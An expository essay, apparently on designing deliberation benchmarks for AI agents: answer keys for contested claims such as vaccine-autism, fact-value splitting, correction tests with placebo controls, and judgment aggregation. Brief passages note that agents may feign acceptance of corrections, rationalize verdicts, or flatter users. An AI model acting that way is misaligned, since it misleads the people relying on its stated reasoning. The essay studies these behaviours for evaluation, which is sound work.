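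No study can exclude an effect of every conceivable size, so a standard of "not ruled out" would leave every claim of harm open forever. The CDC also applies a looser standard to evidence for a link. It presents a correlation between aluminum in vaccines and rising autism rates as grounds for further research, although this is weaker evidence than the studies it discounts, and the MMR vaccine contains no aluminum. The revised page cites no new study that found a link between MMR and autism, so the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism remains refuted, as it was before November 2025.

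In July 2026, the health department edited the page again while the committee chair, Senator Bill Cassidy, was deciding whether to support the nominee for CDC director. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website* (Owermohle, 2026) reported that the page now included a note that "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism." The page still said that studies had not ruled out a link, according to *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (Mother Jones, 2026), and Cassidy conceded in a television interview that the page was not a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) found that Kennedy's own research into the causes of autism had produced no evidence of a link by mid-August.

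Public opinion is no better as an authority. The evidence against the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism did not weaken between June 2021 and August 2026, but the share of surveyed US adults who said the claim was false fell from 74% to 68%, according to International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026).

The case suggests some rules for keeping an answer key:

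- Base ratings on research reviews and the studies behind them, and not on an agency's summary of them.
- Use reviewers from more than one country or institution, so that a single political decision can't change them all.
- Record the exact claim, the rating, its date and the evidence, with archived copies of web pages.
- Change a rating only in response to new evidence or a newly discovered flaw in the old evidence.
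- Keep earlier versions of the key, and report which version produced each score.

A language model trained before an important study came out may repeat what was then the best-supported answer. The answer is still wrong, but the mistake reveals little about how well the group deliberates unless someone in the discussion has the newer evidence, which the designer can provide in the item. An agent may also argue, correctly, that the CDC no longer endorses the statement that vaccines don't cause autism. A scorer should rate that claim separately from any claim about whether vaccines cause autism.

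Choosing reviewers still involves judgment. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* asks whose perspective shapes a rubric for deciding when a change of mind is principled, and the same question applies to an answer key. Publishing the evidence behind each rating lets critics challenge a particular rating without rejecting the whole benchmark, though it doesn't make the key neutral.

### Words that describe and judge at once

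Other claims are hard to rate because they contain a word that combines description with judgment. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "thick" for the concepts behind such words, which include courage, treachery and brutality. Whether an act is brutal depends on what happened, but calling it brutal also normally implies a reason not to do it. Thin concepts, such as good and right, express a judgment with much less description.

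A thick concept such as cruelty may not split into a factual description and a value judgment. R. M. Hare and other philosophers thought such concepts could be split, so that "cruel" might mean "causes great suffering" and "that is wrong." Hilary Putnam rejected this view in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Surgeons who operated before anesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, and someone can be cruel without causing obvious pain, for example by leading a talented young person astray to stop them from fulfilling their potential. John McDowell had argued earlier that people who don't understand the evaluative point of such a concept might be unable to predict how others would apply it to new cases. If so, no purely factual description picks out exactly the cruel acts.

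Defenders of the distinction can reply that failing to find a neat definition doesn't show that "cruel" is inseparable from a judgment, since many ordinary words, such as "game", also resist definition. Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), argues that the judgment is usually something speakers convey by using a thick word rather than part of the word's meaning. Putnam himself objected to a strict dichotomy in which every claim is either wholly factual or wholly evaluative, but he accepted that distinguishing facts from values can be useful for particular purposes.

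Scoring a benchmark is one such purpose, and it doesn't require a definition that works for every case. A designer only has to replace the thick word in one item and check whether people on each side accept the replacement. "Safe" is often easy to replace. "The measles vaccine is safe" can become a factual claim about how often the vaccine causes serious side effects and an evaluative claim that this risk is acceptable. A scorer can then see when two agents agree on the risk but disagree about whether it is acceptable. However, someone has to choose which side effects to include, and agents may no longer argue about safety as people ordinarily do.

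"Cruel" is harder to replace. In an item about solitary confinement, a designer could substitute claims about how isolation affects prisoners' mental health. Someone who calls the practice cruel may accept these claims but also mean that prison officials are indifferent to the suffering they cause, or that no crime could justify it. If the person rejects the rewritten version, the designer should keep the original word, label the claim as contested, and rate only the factual claims around it. This protects the person's view from a wrong score, but leaves part of the dispute with no agreed answer to score against. Dropping the item makes sense only if the two sides use the word so differently that they are answering different questions.

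### How much evidence is enough

The ratings themselves also involve values, according to an argument about inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

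A simple decision rule captures the idea. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $A$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)A < pR$, or

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}.$$

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a 50% probability that it is true. If wrongly accepting it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about whether to accept a claim, because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

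Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Rudner had already answered this reply by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) makes a more practical argument, that scientists can hedge their findings, with ranges or with terms like those of the IPCC, until what they assert is beyond reasonable doubt. How someone weighs the possible errors then makes little difference.

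Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of the rats' livers at different times disagreed about how many showed cancer. When a slide is borderline, a pathologist has to risk either a false alarm or a missed tumor. Values can therefore influence the classification before anyone calculates a probability, and hedging the conclusion may not remove that influence.

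In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguished two roles for values. They may help determine how much evidence is enough, but they may not take the place of evidence. Under this distinction, an agent may demand stronger evidence before approving a chemical because a mistake could poison people, but it may not let its dislike of government requirements lead it to deny that measles spreads in schools.

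A benchmark designer can make the ratings less dependent on values by asking what probability threshold each side would defend for calling a claim settled. A claim should count as established only if its probability exceeds the highest of these thresholds, and as refuted only if the probability that it is false exceeds that same threshold. All other claims are open. One participant could still make every claim open by demanding certainty, so each should have to apply the same standard to evidence on both sides when the stakes are similar. The main drawback is that fewer claims have an answer key.

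If the sides agree about the probabilities but disagree about the threshold, the designer should rewrite the item. "This pesticide is dangerous" could be split into a factual claim about the probability of harm and an evaluative claim such as "Regulators should restrict a pesticide when harm is likely, even before it is certain." The rewritten item addresses the actual disagreement, but agents have to reason about probabilities that people in real disputes seldom mention. If experts disagree because they classify the raw evidence differently, as Douglas's pathologists did, the designer should keep the factual claim and rate it as open.

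### Which facts matter

People can also accept the same facts but disagree about which are relevant, as with the rates of side effects and infection in the measles item. Both rates are factual, but a claim about which rate deserves more weight is usually evaluative.

A few claims about relevance are factual. For example, researchers could test the claim that "infection rates from the 1950s are a good guide to what would happen in schools today" by comparing predictions based on those rates with recent outbreaks. A designer can identify such claims by asking what the fact is supposed to be relevant to. Evidence can show whether a fact helps predict an outcome, but whether it helps decide what to do about that outcome depends partly on values.

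AVeriTeC's cherry-picking label can blur this difference, because annotators have to judge which missing context is important. Suppose an agent mentions that 30 vaccinated children caught measles but leaves out that the area had 10,000 vaccinated children. A reader would probably overestimate the risk of infection after vaccination, so the omission is factually misleading. If a second agent reports the infection rate accurately but never mentions parental rights, it leaves out something other people care about, but it doesn't mislead anyone about measles. A scorer who treated both omissions as factual errors would penalize the second agent for its values.

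Claims about relevance should therefore stay in the item, labeled as evaluative and listed with the facts each side considers important. This makes the item longer, and the list of facts will influence what the agents discuss. Dropping such items would usually be worse, because it would remove many of the disputes in which values determine what people pay attention to. The remaining items would be easier to score, but they would be a poor test of whether minority values survive in ordinary political arguments.

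## Testing whether a position depends on a factual error

Once a designer has rated a claim as refuted, a scorer can find the agents that hold it. Finding the agents whose verdicts depend on it is harder, because an agent may have reasons it didn't write down. The correction test checks whether an agent's verdict stays the same once the agent accepts the correct facts. The scorer records the agent's verdict and reasons, corrects the false claim, confirms that the agent accepts the correction, and asks for both again.

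There are three possible outcomes:

1. The verdict changes, which suggests that it depended on the false claim.
2. The verdict stays the same, and the agent defends it with an evaluative claim that it had already stated before the correction.
3. The verdict stays the same, but the agent defends it on a ground that it had not mentioned before.

In the measles item, the dissenter who objects only because of the autism claim should switch to "require it", which is the first outcome. The dissenter who holds both views should drop the autism claim but keep its verdict, which is the second outcome, because it had already said that parents should decide. The parental-choice dissenter never believed the autism claim, so the scorer has nothing to correct unless the item allows easy exemptions and this agent assumes it doesn't.

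The third outcome is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the autism dissenter accepts the evidence and then writes, for the first time, that parents should decide. It may have cared about parental choice all along and left it out because autism seemed like reason enough. Or it may have invented the principle to avoid changing its answer. If the new reason is a factual claim, such as a different side effect, the scorer should rate that claim and repeat the test if it is refuted.

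Correcting one claim at a time can miss errors that a position depends on. An agent might believe both that the vaccine causes autism and that it doesn't prevent measles, and oppose the requirement for either reason alone. It would still oppose the requirement if only one belief were corrected, but might not if both were. A scorer should correct all of an agent's refuted claims together, and then correct them separately to learn which ones mattered.

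### Disagreement that survives agreement on the facts

The idea behind the test comes from a debate about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people disagree about what is bad and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Realists often reply that many moral disagreements have a simpler explanation, which philosophers call a defusing explanation, such as a factual mistake, bad reasoning or self-interest.

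In *Ethical Theory* (1959), Richard Brandt called a moral disagreement fundamental if it would remain after both sides agreed about the facts. He had looked for an example among the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. Hopi children sometimes tied birds to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that animals feel no pain, but didn't find one. He concluded that the Hopi and their critics differed in their basic attitudes.

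John Doris and Alexandra Plakias made a similar argument in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). They cited psychological research which found that white Southerners in the US were more willing than Northerners to condone violence in response to an insult, and they saw no factual dispute that would explain the difference. Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, disputes their conclusion by appealing to hypotheses about how people make moral judgments and acquire moral norms. Other realists try to explain moral disagreement away by claiming that people who disagree about a moral question still share the same moral values. If that were always true, a benchmark would have no minority views based on different values to protect, but *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) argues that this explanation fails.

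A scorer can use Brandt's criterion without deciding whether realism is true, but the criterion is demanding because it requires agreement on every relevant fact. Brandt could not be sure he had asked the Hopi about every relevant belief, and a scorer who has corrected one claim can't be sure that no other factual error remains. Bad reasoning and self-interest can also explain away a disagreement, and correcting a factual error doesn't remove them. If an agent passes the correction test, the scorer can conclude that its verdict doesn't depend on the corrected errors, but not that the disagreement is fundamental.

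The developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb applied a related idea in experiments in the early 1990s on what she called informational assumptions, the factual beliefs people bring to a moral question. For example, someone might condemn a father for spanking his son but judge him differently if they assumed that spanking helps children learn. Wainryb found that changing such an assumption often changed people's judgments of the act, so two people with the same moral principles can judge an act differently.

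Her approach also suggests a way to test open claims, which a scorer can't correct because nobody knows whether they are true. The scorer can tell one copy of an agent to assume the claim is true and another to assume it is false, then ask each for its verdict. If both give the same verdict, it probably doesn't depend on that claim. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than a real correction, since an agent may not predict its own behavior accurately.

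### What people do when they know more

Political scientists have tried to estimate how public opinion would change if people were better informed. *How smart is the American voter?* describes Bartels's 1996 study of US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He used survey data to estimate how voting varied with political knowledge among people with similar social and demographic characteristics. He then predicted how each voter would have voted if they had known as much as the best-informed people. The probability that an individual would vote for a given candidate differed from this prediction by about 10 percentage points on average. Many differences canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

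Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). He found that a lack of political knowledge made the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

These simulations compare different people, so they provide only limited evidence about how correcting a person's beliefs would affect their opinion. A well-informed voter may resemble an uninformed one in age, income and education but differ in temperament or interest in politics. The simulations also use general political knowledge, so they don't identify which particular belief a person's opinion depends on.

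In a survey experiment reported in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) told a randomly chosen group of Americans that the crime rate had been falling, or that foreign aid took up less than one cent of every dollar the government spent. They were less supportive of spending more on prisons or cutting foreign aid than people who weren't told these facts. Gilens also found that measures of general knowledge didn't adequately capture the effect of such facts, so a person who knows a great deal about politics can still base an opinion on one wrong number.

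Other corrections have changed people's beliefs but had little effect on their attitudes. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran two experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. The first used two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people. Some participants read a news article about Donald Trump's suggestion that crime was rising sharply, and others read a version that added FBI statistics showing a long-term decline. A control group read about birdwatching.

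In the smaller sample, Trump supporters' belief that crime had increased averaged 4.17 on a five-point scale without the fact-check and 3.31 with it. Their opinion of Trump did not change significantly. Those who saw the fact-check also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate, at an average of 2.7 out of 4, than Trump supporters who had read his claim without it (3.0). A scorer who asked only about the crime rate would have seen their beliefs move toward the statistics but missed their lower trust in them.

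The second experiment followed a televised debate in which Trump talked about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. The fact-check reduced his supporters' misperceptions about unemployment in those states by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, they were somewhat less likely to think he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him.

These supporters did not necessarily all have a value-based reason for their choice. People support a candidate for many reasons, and someone whose support never depended on the crime rate has no reason to withdraw it on learning that the rate has fallen. In a deliberation benchmark, the scorer should therefore correct a claim that the agent has given as a reason for its verdict.

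Americans tend to overestimate the number of immigrants in the country, and those who overestimate it more tend to view immigration less favorably. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether correct information would change those views. They told some survey respondents that about 12 of every 100 people in the United States were born abroad. In one experiment, Sides reported in Good Authority, estimates fell by six points among people who saw the information and by 11 among those whose earlier estimates the researchers explicitly corrected. But across the seven experiments in the published paper, conducted over 11 years, the information did little to change attitudes toward immigration.

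One explanation is that people oppose immigration for some other reason and then give a high estimate because it fits their opposition. If so, correcting the estimate leaves their reason for opposing immigration in place. However, Sides mentions a study in which a broader set of facts, including information about how well immigrants assimilate, increased support for immigration.

The results of individual experiments also varied. The experiments measured support for reducing immigration on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean more support. In 2006, people who only guessed the size of the immigrant population averaged 3.51, and those who also received a correction averaged 3.74. In 2008, people who received the correct information averaged 3.53, compared with 3.83 for those who guessed. Either result alone might have persuaded a researcher that information has an effect, but the two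 effects were in opposite directions. When Hopkins and colleagues combined two larger experiments from 2010, the difference between people who received the information and people who guessed was only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.07.

### Answers that express loyalty

People may not believe the factual claims they make. For example, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions about politics, such as whether unemployment has risen under a particular president. Some of these answers may be expressive, meaning that people give them to support their party and not because they believe them.

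Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested this by offering people small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. The researchers also found that people often recognize when they don't know the answer. Guessing may explain part of the gap, since someone who has no idea whether unemployment rose can still pick the answer that favors their party.

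A small payment probably wouldn't motivate a language model, but the problem of expressive answers still applies. An agent whose instructions describe it as a vaccine skeptic may repeat the autism claim because it suits the role. It may also say it accepts a correction and then ignore it. A scorer can ask a separate copy of the agent about the claim, in private and without mentioning the policy, and compare that answer with what the agent says when defending its verdict. The private answer may not be what the model believes either, but a mismatch is a good reason not to assume the public answer is sincere.

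### Deliberative Polls as a standard

Another approach is to compare changes of opinion with those of people who have had time to learn about and discuss an issue. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts, and answers the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s.

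In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used four such polls to judge how language models influence people. They asked each of 4,088 Americans about a set of proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. About a quarter of the participants talked to the model about travel instead of the proposals, to control for the experience of using a chatbot.

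Participants who discussed the proposals shifted, on average, in similar directions to people in the Deliberative Polls. The association was statistically significant for the questions about US policy (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no evidence of an association among participants who talked about travel.

The effect on polarization was different. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale in the original polls, but did not change significantly after conversations with a model. The spread of participants' opinions increased slightly, but not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do.

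This standard doesn't require a list of correct answers, and people who disagree about a policy may still agree that a Deliberative Poll is a fair way to reconsider it. But participants learn facts, hear new arguments and spend time with people who disagree with them, so it's hard to tell which of these changed their views. A shift in the average also can't show whether one person's position depended on a factual error, and it can hide a minority that heard all the evidence and kept its view because of its values.

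Hewitt and colleagues don't recommend training models to match the polls. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and a model might sometimes give someone a better reason to move in the opposite direction. The polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. For a deliberation benchmark, Deliberative Polls could help check whether a group of agents responds to information roughly as people do, but they can't replace a correction test for individual agents.

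### A protocol for AI agents

Testing a person changes that person, so a researcher can't see what the same person would have said without the correction. A scorer can come closer with AI agents by making several copies of an agent with the same instructions and the same first answer, and giving each copy different information. No accepted protocol exists for deliberation benchmarks, but this one follows from the experiments above:

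1. Before any discussion, ask the agent for its verdict, its reasons, and a rating of each factual and evaluative claim in the item.
2. Give one copy a correction of every refuted claim it holds, with the evidence but without any recommendation about the verdict.
3. Give a second copy a placebo correction, which corrects a false claim that has no bearing on the verdict.
4. Ask a third copy the same questions again without new information, as a no-peer control.
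5. Ask every copy for its verdict, reasons and ratings again, using the same wording.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices a model makes when it writes.

The discussion should use the original agents, which haven't received any correction. Otherwise the errors would be gone before the discussion starts, and the benchmark couldn't measure whether the group corrects them. Testing before the discussion also prevents the scorer from confusing the effect of the facts with pressure from other agents. The scorer should test agents in the majority too, since a majority verdict can depend on an error just as easily.

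The survey that Flechtner reproduces is a good model for the ratings because it can show a change in belief without a change in policy preference. But its instructions limit agents to numbers, so a scorer would have to add a request for reasons to distinguish the second outcome from the third. The second survey also includes the agents' previous answers, with an instruction to "update" them. That wording encourages change, and Hao and colleagues found that a prompt to reconsider nearly doubled the rate at which agents changed their answers on one benchmark. A neutral prompt would say that the agent may keep or change its answers.

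The placebo correction controls for the possibility that an agent may change its verdict just because it was told it was wrong. An article about birdwatching or a conversation about travel, which correct nothing, can't control for this. In the measles item, the scorer could give the autism dissenter a second false belief at the start, such as that the United States first licensed a measles vaccine in 1953. The placebo would correct the year to 1963, which should make no difference to whether schools require vaccination today. The placebo and the real correction should be similar in length and equally confident in tone.

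The effect of the correction is then the difference between two rates:

$$D = p_C - p_P,$$

where $p_C$ is the share of runs in which the verdict changes after the real correction and $p_P$ is the share in which it changes after the placebo. If each rate comes from $n$ independent runs, the standard error of $D$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_C(1-p_C)+p_P(1-p_P)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the autism dissenter changes its verdict in 14 of 20 runs after the correction and in 3 of 20 after the placebo. The difference is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.80, which is good evidence that the verdict depended on the autism claim. With five runs of each kind, three changes after the correction and one after the placebo would give a difference of 0.40, but the interval would include zero. A scorer who ran each version once could easily mistake random variation for dependence on a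 fact, just as a reader of the 2006 or 2008 immigration experiment could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Some copies will reject the correction, and the scorer can't tell from their verdicts what they would decide if they believed the correct facts. Dropping these runs can bias the result, since copies that accept a correction may also be the ones that change their minds easily. It is better to report the difference for all runs together, along with the share of runs in which the agent accepted the correction. If that share is low, the test is inconclusive, and the scorer should try clearer evidence before calling the agent a value minority.

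### Agents that follow their instructions

Benchmark designers often create minority views by giving an agent a persona, a description of the character it should play. An agent told "You oppose school vaccine requirements" may keep its verdict after any factual correction because changing it would break the instruction. The test would then classify a view based on a factual error as value dissent.

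A designer can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent evidence and values and letting it choose its verdict. The autism dissenter could start with an article that claims a link between the vaccine and autism, and an instruction to put children's health first. If the instructions say "You believe that vaccines cause autism", the agent may refuse the correction to stay in character. Presenting the false claim as something the agent has read leaves it free to change its mind. Wan and colleagues took this approach in an experiment that gave one agent misinformation as evidence.

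The designer can also vary the persona. If an agent told to value parental choice keeps opposing the requirement, but an otherwise identical agent without that instruction changes its verdict, the first agent probably kept its verdict because of the assigned value. If neither agent changes its verdict, something else in the prompt may be responsible, or the underlying model may already lean that way.

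This doesn't settle whether a role-playing agent has values of its own, but many benchmarks don't need to settle that, because the agent only has to represent a view that some people hold. Designers of those benchmarks should still be careful about agents that abandon a position as soon as someone corrects one claim. The people in the experiments of Nyhan and Hopkins often accepted a correction without changing their attitudes, so such an agent may be a convenient test subject but represent those people poorly. Designers who want realistic agents need to compare them with human data on the same correction, but for most items such data don't exist.

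### Reasons that come after the verdict

A verdict that survives a correction may also be a rationalization. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* summarizes research on motivated reasoning, according to which people reach the conclusions they want as long as they can construct reasonable justifications for them. If a correction removes one justification, they may find another. A language model can produce a fluent defense of almost any position, so it will seldom run out of justifications.

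It helps to record an agent's reasons before the correction, because the agent can't have invented them in response to the correction. That is why the second and third outcomes need separate labels. But reasons given earlier can still be rationalizations, and an agent may be sincere about a reason it first gives afterward. For example, someone who believes that a vaccine harms children has little need to mention parental rights, and may only think about them after they stop believing the vaccine is harmful.

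A scorer can learn more by changing the item to meet the agent's new objection than by asking the agent whether it is sincere. Suppose the autism dissenter now says that parents should decide. The scorer could let any parent get an exemption by signing a form. An agent that cares about parental choice should object much less to this version. If it opposes the requirement just as strongly and offers yet another reason, its verdict probably didn't depend on parental choice. The scorer can also ask about a different case that raises the same principle, such as whether a school should need parents' permission to give a child painkillers.

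Neither check is conclusive. People apply even sincerely held principles inconsistently, and an agent may have a good reason for treating two cases differently. Still, a new ground that continues to affect the agent's answers when the details change deserves more credit than one the agent uses only to defend the original verdict. A scorer who can't tell which kind of ground it is should record the verdict as surviving on a new ground and score it under the rule for mixed items.

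## Finding the minority when facts and values are counted separately

When a correction changes an agent's verdict, it can also change which agents are in the minority. An agent can be outnumbered on the verdict while agreeing with the majority on every claim the verdict depends on.

Suppose three agents discuss whether schools should require measles vaccination. They agree that schools should require it if and only if the vaccine is safe and protecting the community outweighs parental choice. "Safe" here means only that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, so that the first condition is a factual claim.

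| | The vaccine is safe | Protection outweighs parental choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Require it |
| Agent 2 | No | Yes | Do not require it |
| Agent 3 | Yes | No | Do not require it |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Do not require it, 2 to 1 |

Agent 1 alone supports the requirement, although most of the group agrees with it on each claim. The other two agents share a verdict but disagree with each other on both claims. Agent 2 is in the minority on safety because it has a fact wrong, and agent 3 is in the minority on parental choice because it holds a different value.

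If someone corrects agent 2's error, agent 2 accepts both claims and switches to "require it". The group then favors the requirement by two to one, which makes agent 3 the minority on the verdict even though its views haven't changed.

The whole-item survival score would track agent 1, which held the only minority verdict at the start, so it would be 1.00 whether agent 3 gives in on parental choice or someone corrects agent 2.

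### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts in the 1980s, though *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If two of three judges accept each point but only one accepts both, a majority finds the defendant not liable. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma, and it arises because the majorities for the separate claims contain different people. In the measles case, agents 1 and 3 accept that the vaccine is safe, agents 1 and 2 put protection first, and only agent 1 does both.

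People can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reasons for it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety device to prevent electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three vote against the sacrifice. A survival score would show no minority here, although each employee is alone in rejecting one of the claims.

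When a verdict requires every claim, each claim can win a majority even though the verdict doesn't. But a majority for the verdict guarantees a majority for each claim, because anyone who accepts the verdict accepts all the claims (*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues*, 2010). When any one of several reasons is enough, the verdict can win a majority even though none of the reasons does. List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, gives the example of three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. All three vote for protection, but each reason is rejected by two of them.

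List also estimates how often such mismatches occur. Two claims allow four combinations of views. If every agent is equally likely to hold any of the four, a large group has about a one-in-four chance of accepting both claims by majority. Only about a quarter of its members accept both, so a majority almost always rejects the verdict, and the mismatch rate approaches 25%. If every probability distribution over the four combinations is equally likely instead, the rate approaches 12.5%. But if each agent has a 60% chance of accepting each claim, independently, only 36% of agents accept both, and a mismatch is almost certain in a large group. Agents that run on the same model probably don't form their views independently, so a designer should count mismatches in the benchmark's own data instead of relying on these figures.

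### List and Pettit's impossibility result

A different voting rule would not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions, $P$ and $Q$, along with "$P$ and $Q$" and its negation. In the measles case, $P$ is the safety claim, $Q$ is the claim that protection outweighs parental choice, and "$P$ and $Q$" is the verdict "require it".

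Each person's judgments must be complete (accepting every proposition or its negation), consistent (never accepting both) and deductively closed (accepting whatever follows from the propositions they accept). List and Pettit then place three conditions on the method that turns these judgments into a group judgment:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
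- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit prove that no method can satisfy all three conditions and always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The measles case gives the proof for three agents. $P$, $Q$ and "not both $P$ and $Q$" have two supporters each, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because $P$ and $Q$ together entail "$P$ and $Q$". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "$P$ and $Q$". That entails $P$, which the group has not accepted, so its judgments are not deductively closed.

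This result doesn't affect a scorer that only records positions, since a record of who accepts what doesn't have to form a consistent set of judgments. It matters if a benchmark requires a joint verdict with reasons, because the group has to give up one of the conditions. The group could let one agent decide, which violates anonymity, or require a large majority, which leaves some propositions undecided. With two claims and a verdict, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds on each prevents a contradiction, but in a group of three that means unanimity, so the measles group would decide nothing.

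Discussion may also bring the agents' views close enough together for majority voting to produce consistent judgments. List and Pettit describe one pattern that guarantees this for an odd number of people: they can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The measles group fits this pattern if agent 2 drops its error, but also if agent 3 gives in, so consistent group judgments are not evidence that the discussion went well.

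### Voting on claims and voting on verdicts

The remaining option is to treat some propositions as more basic than others, which violates systematicity. The group votes on the claims and derives its verdict from the results. In the measles case, this produces "require it", while a direct vote on the verdict produces "do not require it".

List connects these procedures to two views of democracy. On one view, a group should decide only what to do and leave its members' reasons private, since people may never agree on reasons and may find each other's reasons offensive. On the other, a decision is legitimate only if the group can defend it with reasons it has also decided on as a group. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, add that voting on claims makes a decision easier to contest, because critics can see which claims it rests on.

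When every claim is factual, we can also compare the procedures for accuracy. Suppose a university grants tenure only to candidates who excel at both teaching and research, and each committee member judges each quality correctly 65% of the time. A member then has only about a 42% chance (0.65 × 0.65) of recognizing that an excellent candidate meets both requirements. In a large committee, a direct vote will almost always deny tenure to excellent candidates, while separate votes on teaching and research will almost always get both right.

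Direct voting can do better than voting on claims in small committees whose members are less competent, especially when few candidates deserve tenure. Bovens and Rabinowicz trace this advantage to correct verdicts that members reach through mistaken judgments. A member who mistakes a good researcher and poor teacher for a poor researcher and good teacher will still vote correctly against tenure. If the aim is to be right for the right reasons, voting on claims is better.

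List identifies another exception, in which people can tell that something is wrong but not what. For example, six of nine engineers might suspect a fault in a spacecraft, with a different pair blaming each of three components. If the engineers vote on the whole craft, they find a fault by six to three, but if they vote on each component separately, they clear each one by seven to two. So when a designer splits a broad factual claim into narrower ones, the scorer should still ask about the broad claim.

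These comparisons don't apply to the measles verdict, because one of its claims is evaluative. Voting on claims gives the verdict that the group reaches after agent 2 is corrected, but only because the majority is right about safety. If two of the three agents believed the autism claim, the verdict would be based on their error. And if agent 2 had objected to a second evaluative claim instead of a factual one, voting on claims would impose a requirement that two of the three agents oppose, with no error to justify overruling them. A scorer should therefore record both results and treat neither as the correct verdict.

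### Agreement for opposite reasons

Agents 2 and 3 oppose the requirement for unrelated reasons. People can also agree on an action for reasons that directly conflict. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If a gentleman thinks he will win with probability $p$, the expected value of the duel to him is

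$$p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5,$$

which is greater than zero only if $p$ is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both want to fight because each believes that he has at least an 85% chance of winning. They cannot both be right, since their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. They also want opposite outcomes. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would expect a value of −2, and neither would fight.

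This is a problem for the Pareto principle, a standard assumption in economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement without shared reasons spurious unanimity and argues that it gives society no reason to adopt the preference. Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the principle only to choices where everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. They argue that the gentlemen's agreement doesn't justify the duel, but they don't claim that the duel should not take place.

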